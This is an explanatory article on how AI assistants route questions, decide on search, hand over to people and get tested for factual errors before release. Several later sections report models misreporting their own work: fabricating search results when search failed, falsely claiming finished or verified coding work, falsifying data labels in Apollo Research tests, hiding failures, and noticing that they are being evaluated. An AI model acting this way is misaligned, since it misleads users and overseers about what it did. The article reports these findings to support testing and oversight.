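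The GPT-5 router chose between the fast model and the thinking model before either answered. OpenAI kept training it on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. The first two signals depend on users noticing a problem. The student who accepts "2014" doesn't switch models and may even prefer the confident reply, so her behaviour would train the router to keep choosing the fast model, and only the data on correctness could counteract that.

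Complaints began at once, partly because OpenAI removed the older models without notice when it launched GPT-5. Willison reported that existing GPT-4o chats opened in GPT-5. Some users found the routing opaque and unreliable, according to The Decoder, and some suspected OpenAI of steering expensive requests to cheaper models. Within a week OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back for paying users and let people choose a model. Users could now also see which model had written a reply by hovering over the "Regenerate" button.

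OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record how automatic switching then gave way to manual choice:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 launches with automatic switching |
| August 12, 2025 | Users can choose Auto, Fast or Thinking |
| September 17, 2025 | Paying users can set how long the thinking model reasons |
| December 11, 2025 | Free users and those on Go, the cheapest paid plan, lose automatic switching and get the fast model by default |
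| March 17, 2026 | Automatic switching becomes an option in a settings menu |
| August 6, 2026 | Subscribers to the Plus and Pro plans get a slider for effort |
| September 14, 2026 | Plus and Pro lose automatic switching to deeper reasoning |

OpenAI said the December rollback was meant to maximise choice. Free users could still select the thinking model from a menu. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should instead have taught people that a faster answer is often a worse one.

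Manual choice leaves the decision to the user, who has the least information for making it. The student knows whether she is in a hurry, but not whether the model has learned the Norwick date, and her question looks easy. The Decoder doubted that the new slider would help much, because users had largely ignored the earlier model switcher. Manual choice does prevent hidden switching, and it suits people who know that their task is hard.

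When OpenAI introduced the slider, it also began using the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for both quick and deep answers for Plus and Pro users. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) says that choosing more effort should no longer feel like switching to a different model with its own tone. OpenAI had planned to combine quick and deep answering in one model since GPT-5's launch.

A better default model also reduces the harm when users don't ask for more effort. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, responses with at least one factual error were 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default. They were 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that free users get. On two other sets of prompts, one heavy on facts and one of conversations that users had flagged for errors, Sol's factual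 error rates were roughly 60% lower, but Luna's were only about 30% lower. An LLM grader with web access found the errors in all three sets. These figures compare different models, so they don't show the effect of moving the slider.

ChatGPT still switches models automatically for safety reasons, and its voice mode can use a stronger model for a search or a hard question. In late November 2026, companies on the Business plan could still let ChatGPT add reasoning by itself, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

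### When more reasoning helps

Developers using GPT-5.6 can choose among six effort levels, from none to max. OpenAI advises those moving from an older model to keep their current level, compare it with the one below, and use the higher levels only where they have measured a gain. This is good advice because more effort often doesn't improve answers to factual questions.

Some reasoning usually gives better results than none. *HalluWorld* (2026) is a benchmark that checks answers against artificial worlds whose facts the testers control. In the version set in a computer terminal, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 86.4% without reasoning to about 95% with it. Further increases in reasoning effort did not steadily improve accuracy. Medium effort did slightly worse than low, high did best, and the level above high did slightly worse than high.

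Some of the questions tested whether the model would report that it had no way to determine the answer. On these, GPT-5.5 did worse at three of the four reasoning levels than with no reasoning. It did better only at high effort, where it scored 84.3%.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 models on factual questions without search. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and to say "I don't know" otherwise, then varied how long the models reasoned. Accuracy hardly moved for most of them. One model, o4-mini, used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change. The share of wrong answers often rose, as it did for four of these six models on SimpleQA:

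| Model | Change in wrong answers with more reasoning |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 points |
| o3-mini | +12 points |
| GPT-5 | +9 points |
| Grok-3 mini | −4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 points |

The changes came mostly from how often the models attempted an answer. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined at lower effort. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors mainly because it declined more often, and only about 7% of the errors it avoided became correct answers.

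The written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b shows how a model can become more confident in a guess without checking it. Asked when a researcher had received an honour, the model first wrote "maybe in 2005". It then produced supporting details it could not check and ended up fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong. At high effort, wrong answers to SimpleQA questions first appeared 17% of the way through the reasoning on average, compared with 46% at low effort, so most of the extra reasoning came after the wrong answer had appeared.

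The paper also gives a theoretical reason for the flat accuracy. Without search, a reply can depend only on the question and the model's weights. Reasoning can combine information from both, which is how it solves a maths problem, but it can't supply a date that neither the question nor the weights contain. The result applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. On questions that combine several facts, GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort, but nothing more at high effort.

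These models are from 2025. Newer ones may be better at stopping when they lack the answer, but the theoretical limit still applies to them. An operator should therefore raise the effort for planning, calculation and requests with many conditions, and use search for obscure facts.

A setting's behavior can change while its name stays the same. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI deliberately shortened ChatGPT's thinking in two settings and accidentally shortened it in a third, Extended, which people choose when they want more reasoning. It restored Extended on February 4. An operator can detect such a change by logging the number of reasoning tokens as well as the setting.

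### Deciding when to search

For short factual questions, search helps far more than a better model does. GPT-5's thinking model answered 55% of SimpleQA correctly without the web. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluHard* that it got 95.1% right with web search. The two figures come from separate reports, but the 40-point gain is much larger than the nine-point gap between GPT-5's fast and thinking models. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong, so scores can't rise much further.

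SimpleQA suits search unusually well because each question has one short answer that is easy to recognise on a page. Fan and colleagues therefore built a harder test from 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming. Another model played the user and asked follow-up questions, and the tested model had to cite sources for its claims. A claim counted as hallucinated if its reference was wrong or the source didn't support the claim.

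Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated about 60% of its claims without search and about 30% with it. In many of the errors that remained with search, the model cited a real source that didn't contain what it attributed to it. The researchers deliberately chose specialised questions, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Errors also became more common later in the conversations, as models built on their earlier mistakes.

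Search may have few errors to fix on well-documented subjects. Fan and colleagues note that, without browsing, GPT-5 models had an error rate of only about 1% on LongFact, a test that asks for long answers on such subjects. A better model also helps, whether or not it can search. In OpenAI's tests on open-ended questions, GPT-5's thinking model made less than a fifth as many factual errors as the older o3, with and without browsing.

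The product therefore has to predict which questions need a search. Suppose that an assistant gets 40% of the questions that need one right without searching and 90% right with it. On the other questions, it gets 97% right without searching and 95% with it, because irrelevant pages sometimes mislead it. If 200 of 1,000 questions need a search, the results are:

| Policy | Searches | Right answers |
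|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0 | 856 |
| Always search | 1,000 | 940 |
| A rule that finds 90% of the questions that need search, plus 10% of the others | 260 | 944 |
| A perfect rule | 200 | 956 |

The imperfect rule is barely more accurate than always searching, but it runs about a quarter as many searches. Its main benefits are speed and cost. A missed search also does much more damage than a needless one. If p is the chance that a question needs a search, searching raises accuracy when

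p × 50 points > (1 − p) × 2 points

which is true whenever p is above about 4%. Even if delay and expense raise that threshold to 20%, the product should search in many cases where the answer will turn out not to need it.

Relying on the model's own confidence to decide when to route a question is risky, since models are most overconfident about rare facts. Fixed rules are safer for some requests. A product could always search when the user asks for a reference, a price, a current law or the holder of an office, and skip the search when the user wants to shorten a paragraph.

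Search can also introduce errors. The page it finds may describe a different town called Norwick, or an early plan that the schools later changed. The student would then get the wrong year with a working link, which may make her less likely to doubt the answer. For important facts, the product can look for a second source that doesn't copy the first, and give the date of each page. More searching isn't always safer, since Onweller and colleagues found that citation support fell as models made more tool calls.

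The search tool can also fail without the user knowing. When OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors, o3 gave a deceptive reply in 61% of cases, for example by making up search results. GPT-5's thinking model did so in 11%. The product's software can detect a failed search, so it can display "Search failed" itself instead of relying on the model to report the failure.

In April 2026, ChatGPT gained "Fast answers", a feature that responds more quickly when a question is common, needs no personal response and has a high-confidence answer ready. It does not use past chats or memory. This is sensible for a question about the Seven Wonders of the World, but a question can look general when a good answer depends on something the user said earlier. A user who told the assistant about a nut allergy last month might ask for the most popular Thai dishes and get a list that doesn't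 account for the allergy.

### Switching models in the middle of a conversation

A router that chooses a model for each message can change the assistant's manner from one reply to the next. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that moved sensitive and emotional messages to a different model. After strong reactions from GPT-4o users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). Someone describing a bad week could get a warm reply, then a formal one, then a warm one again, and might take the formal reply as a rebuff even if it was the safest of the three.

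Users can't always tell when a system has switched models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, from June 2026, says that ChatGPT might not show that the fast model had passed a request to the thinking model if the reasoning was brief. Two similar questions could therefore get answers of different quality for no visible reason.

Switching models can also cause context loss, because the models may have different context windows. In June 2026, a Plus subscriber had a window of 32,000 tokens with the fast model. Selecting the thinking model manually raised this to 256,000, half of it for input, but an automatic switch to that model did not. Suppose the student has pasted in articles totalling 100,000 tokens and selects the thinking model to discuss them. If she then selects the fast model for a quick follow-up, more than two-thirds of the conversation no longer fits. The reply may ignore her rule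 about teenagers, even though the previous reply followed it.

Usage limits can force a switch to another model in the middle of a long task. Subscribers on the Plus plan were switched to a smaller model after 160 messages in three hours. On the $200 Pro plan in late November 2026, users who reached the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro were switched automatically to GPT-5.6 at medium effort. A product can reduce the harm by announcing the change before the next reply and offering to wait. It should also check that the user's requirements still fit in the new model's context window, and add a saved list of them if they don't.

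To investigate a complaint, the operator needs a record of how each reply was produced: which model answered, its effort setting, the size of its context window, whether a search ran and why the router chose that route. Without this record, the operator can mistake a routing fault for an unreliable model.

### Handing over to a person

People cost far more than models, so a product can't send them every doubtful answer. Suppose the cascade described earlier passes 150 of the strong model's least certain answers to a person, at $4 each. These contain 60 of the strong model's 100 errors, and the person gets five of the 150 wrong. The total falls from 280 errors to 225 at a cost of $600, or about $11 for each error removed, compared with 6 cents for each error the strong model removed.

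The decision should therefore depend on stakes as well as confidence. As a rough rule that ignores the person's own mistakes, a handover pays when

chance that the answer is wrong × harm if it is > cost of the person's time

If it costs $4 to have a person check an answer, the check is worthwhile for a $500 refund answer with a 2% chance of being wrong, because the expected cost of the error is $10. It isn't worthwhile for a film's release date with a 40% chance of being wrong and $5 of harm if it is, because the expected cost is $2. A product that escalates only its least confident answers would wrongly send the release date to a person and leave the refund unchecked.

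In customer support, the clearest signals that a conversation should go to a person are a request for one, a second failed attempt at the same problem, and a promise the assistant has no authority to make. The small monitor that Baidya and colleagues built could also warn when a conversation is going badly. The Air Canada chatbot's reply about bereavement fares would have triggered none of these, since the customer was satisfied with it at the time. Questions about refunds and exceptions need their own rule, such as quoting the written policy or passing the customer to staff.

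A router that looks for alarming words will miss some medical conversations that need a handover, because some patients mention nothing alarming. Handler and colleagues found that models most often answered too soon with such patients. The assistant should first ask what a nurse would ask, such as how long the pain has lasted and what medicines the person takes, and then decide whether to hand the conversation over. In a legal product, a user may not know that a deadline exists, so a court document or an eviction notice is a better trigger for a handover than a worried tone.

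False alarms can also do harm when the stakes are very high. ChatGPT's trusted contact feature, introduced in May 2026, lets adults name someone whom OpenAI may alert if a conversation about suicide suggests a serious safety concern. Automated systems and trained reviewers both help detect these cases. The reviewers matter because serious cases are so rare that most automatic flags are likely to be false, and each false alert could reveal a private conversation to a friend or relative.

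Handover can also cause a familiar kind of context loss, in which a customer has to repeat to a person what they already told the assistant. The person taking over needs the transcript and a short note giving the request in the customer's own words, the conditions they set, what the assistant has checked, and what it has promised.

The handoff note has to show where each statement came from. If the assistant wrongly told a customer that refunds are available for 90 days, the note might read "Customer is eligible for a refund within 90 days". The employee would take this as fact and might repeat it. A note that read "The assistant told the customer 90 days; nobody has checked the policy" would prompt the employee to look it up.

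A similar problem arises if the employee uses AI to answer. ChatGPT's plugin for Zendesk, a customer-support system, can review tickets and prepare replies. If it starts its draft from the transcript containing the error, and a busy employee approves it, the customer will have waited for a person and received the same mistake again. When a case reaches staff because of a doubtful answer, the employee should read the policy before the draft.

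Finally, staff have to be available to take the conversations the assistant hands over. If the product hands over 200 conversations a day and staff can handle 150, the backlog grows by 50 a day, and urgent cases wait behind trivial ones. The operator can raise the threshold for handing over low-stakes questions, put urgent cases first, and have the assistant state the real waiting time. At two in the morning, "Someone will reply after nine" is more useful to a customer than a promise to connect them now. If a customer reports chest pain, the assistant should give them the emergency number immediately.

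## Testing a new version before release

A new model, a rewritten system prompt or a different routing rule may give the student the right year for Norwick but make other answers worse. An operator can find this out before users do by giving the current version and the new one the same questions and comparing their errors. The test has six steps:

1. Collect prompts from real conversations and remove personal details.
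2. Have both versions answer every prompt with the system prompt, tools and effort setting that users will get.
3. Have an LLM grader split each reply into factual claims and check each claim on the web.
4. Calculate the claim-level error rate (the share of claims that are wrong) and the response-level error rate (the share of replies with at least one wrong claim).
5. Compare the two versions prompt by prompt, and read the replies that got worse.
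6. Give the new version to a small random group of users and check whether the improvement appears there too.

An operator should test a new version at its default setting, because that is what most users get. OpenAI runs its safety tests of new ChatGPT models at their lowest effort setting for the same reason. Published scores may come from a different setting. OpenAI notes that the scores in its launch table for GPT-6 Astra are the highest at any effort level, and that ChatGPT may give slightly different output. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company raised the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5% after first publishing the table, then considered reversing the change because the higher score came from an effort level that customers can't buy.

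The fifth step matters because an average can hide new errors. Suppose both versions answer 1,000 prompts. Both get the same 80 wrong, the current version alone gets another 60 wrong, and the new version alone gets another 40 wrong. The error rate falls from 14% to 12%, but only the 100 prompts on which the versions differ are evidence of a change. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 in about 6% of such tests. This calculation is McNemar's test, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses to compare models on disallowed content. Testers should also read the 40 new errors, because if ten of them are wrong medicine doses, the new version isn't ready, even if its error rate is lower.

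### OpenAI's three prompt sets

OpenAI tested the facts in its ChatGPT models on the same three kinds of prompt in May and August 2026:

| Prompt set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Factuality-heavy | Prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts |
| User-flagged | Conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error |
| High-stakes | Difficult medical, legal and financial prompts |

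In August, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets of prompts. GPT-5.6 Luna matched that reduction only on the high-stakes prompts, so an operator who tested only those would have thought Luna and Sol equally good.

OpenAI warns that the error rates on these prompts do not represent everyday use. It chose prompts on which models are especially likely to hallucinate, partly to make the test sensitive enough to show progress. The same relative improvement takes fewer replies to detect when the error rate is higher. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the response-level rate from 5% to 4%, an operator would need to grade about 6,700 replies from each version. For a fall from 40% to 32%, also a 20% relative reduction, the operator would need about 560 from each.

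The percentage improvement on hard prompts may not carry over to everyday use either. Suppose 5% of a product's prompts are hard, and the new version cuts the error rate on them by 60%, from 40% to 16%. On the other 95%, the rate falls only from 2% to 1.8%. The overall error rate then drops from 3.9% to 2.5%, an improvement of 36%. An operator who wants to know what users will experience therefore needs to test a random sample of ordinary prompts as well as the hard ones.

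### Why old failures favor a new model

User-flagged prompts have another problem, which is that an old model's failures make almost any other model look better. Suppose two models each get 1,000 of 10,000 prompts wrong, but only 500 of the errors are on the same prompts. A tester who collects the first model's failures gets this result:

| Model | Wrong on the 1,000 collected prompts | Wrong on the other 9,000 | Overall error rate |
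|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1,000 | 0 | 10% |
| New | 500 | 500 | 10% |

The new model is no better overall, although it seems to have halved the errors when tested only on the collected prompts. It makes 500 new errors on prompts that the tester left out.

Running the old model again reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Since replies vary, the old model might now get 700 of the collected prompts and 300 of the others wrong. The new model would still appear to make 29% fewer errors. Collecting hard prompts from the failures of a third model outside the comparison is fairer, although a version closely related to that model may share its mistakes.

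Selecting prompts for past errors probably doesn't explain much of OpenAI's August result. Sol improved by about 60% on both the user-flagged prompts and the factuality-heavy ones, which OpenAI did not choose by looking for past errors. Luna improved by about 30% on both. If selection explained most of the gain, the gain should have been clearly larger on the user-flagged prompts.

That comparison isn't available for GPT-6 Astra, because the hallucination tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover only conversations that users flagged. They measure whether the model makes any factual error and whether it repeats the error the user reported. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both, especially at very low effort settings.

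Checking for the reported error is a good way to find out whether a known problem is gone. But selection affects this measure most, since a model can avoid an old mistake by making a different one. If an earlier version gave the student 2014 and the new one gives her 2015, the reported error has disappeared but she still has the wrong year, which the first measure detects.

### Two error rates that can disagree

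A model can seem to make few errors or many, depending on which rate a company publishes. Aigazine, a news site, reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of claims wrong in OpenAI's tests, and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error.

Longer replies have more chances to include an error. If errors occur independently of each other, the two rates are related as follows:

response-level error rate = 1 − (1 − claim-level error rate)^(claims per reply)

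The table compares a current version with two possible replacements.

| Version | Claims per reply | Claims that are wrong | Replies with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| New | 12 | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| New, with longer replies | 15 | 0.8% | 11.4% |

The first replacement has 20% fewer errors per claim than the current version, but only about 4% fewer replies with an error. The second is as accurate per claim as the current version, but more of its replies contain an error.

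This happened with GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on user-flagged conversations, the model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. The 23% figure probably means that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%, since the literal reading would mean that no more than 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were right. If so, the formula implies that GPT-5.5 made about a quarter more claims per response. Users got more correct information from each reply, but almost as many errors as before.

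Which rate matters more depends on how people use the reply. A student who wants one date needs only that claim to be right, but a lawyer who puts the whole reply into a brief needs all of it to be right, so the response-level rate is a better guide to the lawyer's risk.

A model can also lower its response-level rate just by writing less. At a claim-level rate of 1%, cutting replies from 10 claims to 5.5 reduces the share with an error from 9.6% to 5.4% without making any claim more reliable. Shorter replies may explain part of the improvement in GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra. OpenAI reports that, on the response-level measure, GPT-6 Sol made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in user-flagged conversations. On HealthBench, a separate test of health answers, GPT-6 Sol's replies were about 45% shorter than its predecessor's, and it lost 3.8 points partly because it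 left out details that earn points on the test. Astra's HealthBench replies were as long as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, so length is less likely to explain its gain.

An operator can measure whether each reply gave the user what they asked for, as well as whether it contained factual errors. The test should count refusals separately, because "I don't know" contains no factual claim that could be wrong. A scoring rule that penalizes errors can then weigh them against refusals.

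The formula is less exact when errors occur together in the same reply. Suppose 100 replies contain 1,000 claims, ten of them wrong. The response-level rate is 10% if the ten errors are in ten different replies, but 1% if they are all in one reply, for example because the model misidentified the town it was describing. The claim-level rate is 1% either way, so an operator should calculate both rates from the graded replies instead of deriving one from the other.

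### When the grader is wrong

False alarms affect factuality graders just as they affect graders that flag failed conversations, and they can hide an improvement. Suppose the grader catches 80% of wrong claims but also marks 1% of correct claims as wrong:

| Per 10,000 claims | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong claims the grader catches | 80 | 40 |
| Correct claims it marks as wrong | 99 | about 100 |
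| Measured error rate | 1.8% | 1.4% |

The new version makes half as many errors, but the measured error rate falls by only 22% because the number of false alarms hardly changes. At ten claims per reply, the measured share of the current version's replies with at least one error would be about 17%, while the true share is 9.6%.

Grader errors can also make a new version look more accurate when it isn't. Suppose both versions get 1% of claims wrong, but the grader catches 80% of the old version's errors and only 50% of the new version's, which are subtler. Ignoring false alarms, the measured error rate falls from 0.8% to 0.5%. This is a real possibility when a model improves, because the obvious errors are likely to disappear first.

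Preparing the data can cause false alarms too. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, it found more fabricated facts than with GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI suspects that its software for removing personal details caused some of these and may have affected the two models differently. If such software replaced the name of a real town with another, a correct date in the reply would look wrong. In another test described in the same card, GPT-5.5 appeared to produce more hateful content than its predecessor. The apparent increase came from requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's rules allow.

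People should therefore read a sample of the claims the grader marked as wrong, from both versions and without knowing which version wrote them. This gives a good estimate of the false alarms. Missed errors are harder to estimate by reading. In the example, the grader passes more than 9,800 of the current version's claims and only 20 of those are wrong, so a reviewer who checked 500 would expect to find about one error.

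A more practical check is to plant errors. The operator takes 200 replies that people have verified, changes one fact in each, and counts how many of the changes the grader finds. If it finds 160, its catch rate on planted errors is 80%. The planted errors should resemble those the product makes, such as a year that is off by two or a real study cited for the wrong result. Otherwise, a grader that catches only absurd mistakes would look reliable.

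OpenAI compared an earlier grader with human judgments when it launched GPT-5. The factuality section of its August card gives no error rate for the grader. Grader error is probably too small to explain the 60% reduction, but it could easily explain a reported gain of 3%.

### False statements about the assistant's own work

An assistant's statements about what it has done need their own tests, because checking claims on the web can't show whether they are true. If the assistant tells a student "I checked the school's website", testers need to look in the product's log to see whether it did. False statements of this kind may matter more to users than ordinary factual errors, because a user who thinks the assistant has checked something has less reason to check it themselves.

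OpenAI's broken-search-tool test gives the model a task that would normally require a search, but makes the search tool unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. A second test looks for misrepresentation in coding tasks, including false reports that the model has finished something, had access to a tool, verified its work or is still working in the background. At the highest effort setting, OpenAI reports these differences:

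| Comparison | Broken search tool | Coding misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate against GPT-6 Astra's | 10 times as high | 4 times as high |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's against GPT-6 Sol's, on updated tests | Nearly 16 times | Nearly 8 times |
| GPT-5.6 Luna's against GPT-6 Luna's, on updated tests | Nearly 3 times | More than 3 times |

Ratios like these can mislead when one of the rates is close to zero. Later in the same card, after OpenAI had slightly updated the tests, the failure rates for the broken search tool are 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.6% for Astra, a ratio of almost 50, compared with 10 in the first version. If Astra's rate had been 7.8% instead of 1.6%, the ratio would have been 10, but a user would have noticed little difference. The plain failure rates are more useful. An operator should also rerun the current version of the assistant whenever the test changes.

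OpenAI's own products include an instruction meant to prevent such behavior, but OpenAI ran these tests without it, so ChatGPT users should see lower rates. A company that builds an assistant on the same model may not have a similar instruction, and needs to test with its own system prompt.

OpenAI had also picked the coding tasks to provoke false reports. The difference was smaller when OpenAI simulated ordinary work, using 54,218 past coding tasks by its own employees. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation and had both models produce the next turn. Another model then read their reasoning and flagged misbehavior. Astra got lower-severity flags, which include overstating confidence or success, on 13.6% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19.5%. Astra's rate was 30% lower, while the coding test showed a fourfold difference. The two results don't conflict, because the flags cover many kinds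 of misbehavior besides false reports, but the simulation is a better guide to how much a user would notice.

An outside test of Astra had similar results. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave the models a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It falsified none in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do. Apollo cautions against relying on these low rates. It had only three days for testing, and at one high effort setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with users.

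A model's honesty about its own work can get worse from one version to the next even when other results hold steady. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI found its two GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a news headline that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures, but doesn't name the model it was compared with. A user who upgrades to get better code could therefore receive a positive report that omits a test that wouldn't run.

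Smaller updates need the same tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety document for an update 15 days after the models' launch, again covers user-flagged errors and the broken search tool.

An operator can build a version of the search test in an afternoon. The test uses about 100 questions that need current information, half asked with search working and half with search returning an error. In the second half, the assistant should say that the search failed. The first half is a control, because an assistant that always says "I couldn't search" would otherwise get a perfect score. Software can compare most replies with the log, leaving only ambiguous wording to a grader.

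### What the "internal hallucination benchmark" measures

The launch table for GPT-6 Astra has a row called "Internal hallucination benchmark", with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.2% for Astra. These figures almost certainly measure false statements about what the model can do, rather than its overall rate of factual errors. For example, an assistant might say it will send a reminder when it has no way to send one.

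OpenAI lists the benchmark under alignment rather than knowledge. The accompanying text describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra was a third as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its capabilities. This is close to the ratio between the benchmark's two scores, 12.2 and 4.2, which is 2.9 to 1. OpenAI doesn't say that the evaluation and the benchmark are the same test, but no other result in the text fits the benchmark as well.

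The numbers on the page also changed on launch day. Forlini compared archived copies and found that Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4%. Both were back at their original values by the following evening. The improvement therefore went from threefold to almost fivefold and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most tests vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the run.

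A difference of a few percentage points is large when the rate is 4%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gives barely any details of this benchmark, not even the number of test items. With 500 items, 4.2% would be 21 errors, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 6%. With 5,000, the range would narrow to between 3.7% and 4.8%. An operator who reports a test result, even only to colleagues, should include the number of prompts, the settings and the grader, and keep the old figures when correcting them.

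OpenAI's table gives no figures for Claude or Gemini on this benchmark, and the user-flagged conversations come from ChatGPT users, so neither can be used to choose between companies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also publish results on factual questions, but independent testers such as Artificial Analysis run the same questions on models from many companies, which makes comparison easier.

Those tests mostly use questions with one short correct answer. The independent benchmark HalluHard is closer to OpenAI's approach because it checks the claims in long replies. Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on HalluHard is about 30%, even with search, compared with the 0.8% reported for GPT-5.2 Thinking, mostly because the tests differ. Outside results can narrow the list of candidate models, but the final choice requires a test on the product's own prompts.

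### Confirming the result with real users

Before release, an operator can estimate a new version's error rate in ordinary use by replaying recent conversations. The operator cuts each conversation off after the last user message and has the new version write the next reply. OpenAI did this before releasing GPT-5.5, using conversations from GPT-5.4 Thinking to estimate how often the new model would produce disallowed or deceptive replies.

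OpenAI also replayed the conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model that wrote the original replies. The rates should have matched but sometimes differed considerably, which showed that the replay was biased. Other operators can easily run the same check. If the current version has errors in 4% of its live replies but 6% of its replayed ones, something is wrong with the replay, perhaps a missing file or a search tool that now returns different pages. The operator should fix that before trusting any figure for the new version.

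Replaying past conversations can't show how users would respond to the new version. They may ask different follow-up questions, accept answers because they sound more confident, or stop checking sources. Each replay also starts from a history containing the old version's answers, so finding context loss requires separate tests that run whole conversations with the new version.

A live experiment covers these gaps. The operator assigns a small random share of users to the new version, keeps each user on the same version, and has the same grader check a random sample of replies from both groups. Assigning each message separately would mix the two versions within one conversation, and nobody could tell which had caused a later error. Complaints and ratings help to spot sudden trouble, but they would miss most confident factual errors.

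Live results can differ from earlier tests. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies in its online experiments. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy.

Both results could be right. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, and such conversations may be too rare to show up in a short experiment. If a failure occurs in one of 10,000 conversations, an experiment with 5,000 conversations will probably contain none. A live experiment that finds no failures is therefore good evidence against common errors but weak evidence against rare ones. If a rare failure could seriously hurt someone, the operator should fix the problem found in the earlier test, or limit the new version to other uses, before real users encounter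 it.

The operator should decide before the experiment which results would stop the release, because people are tempted to explain away a bad result once the launch date is set. The rule might be that the response-level error rate must not rise, no high-stakes category may get worse, and the assistant must report failed searches at least as often as before. The old version should stay ready to run for a few weeks after the release, so that the operator can switch back the same day if the live figures get worse.
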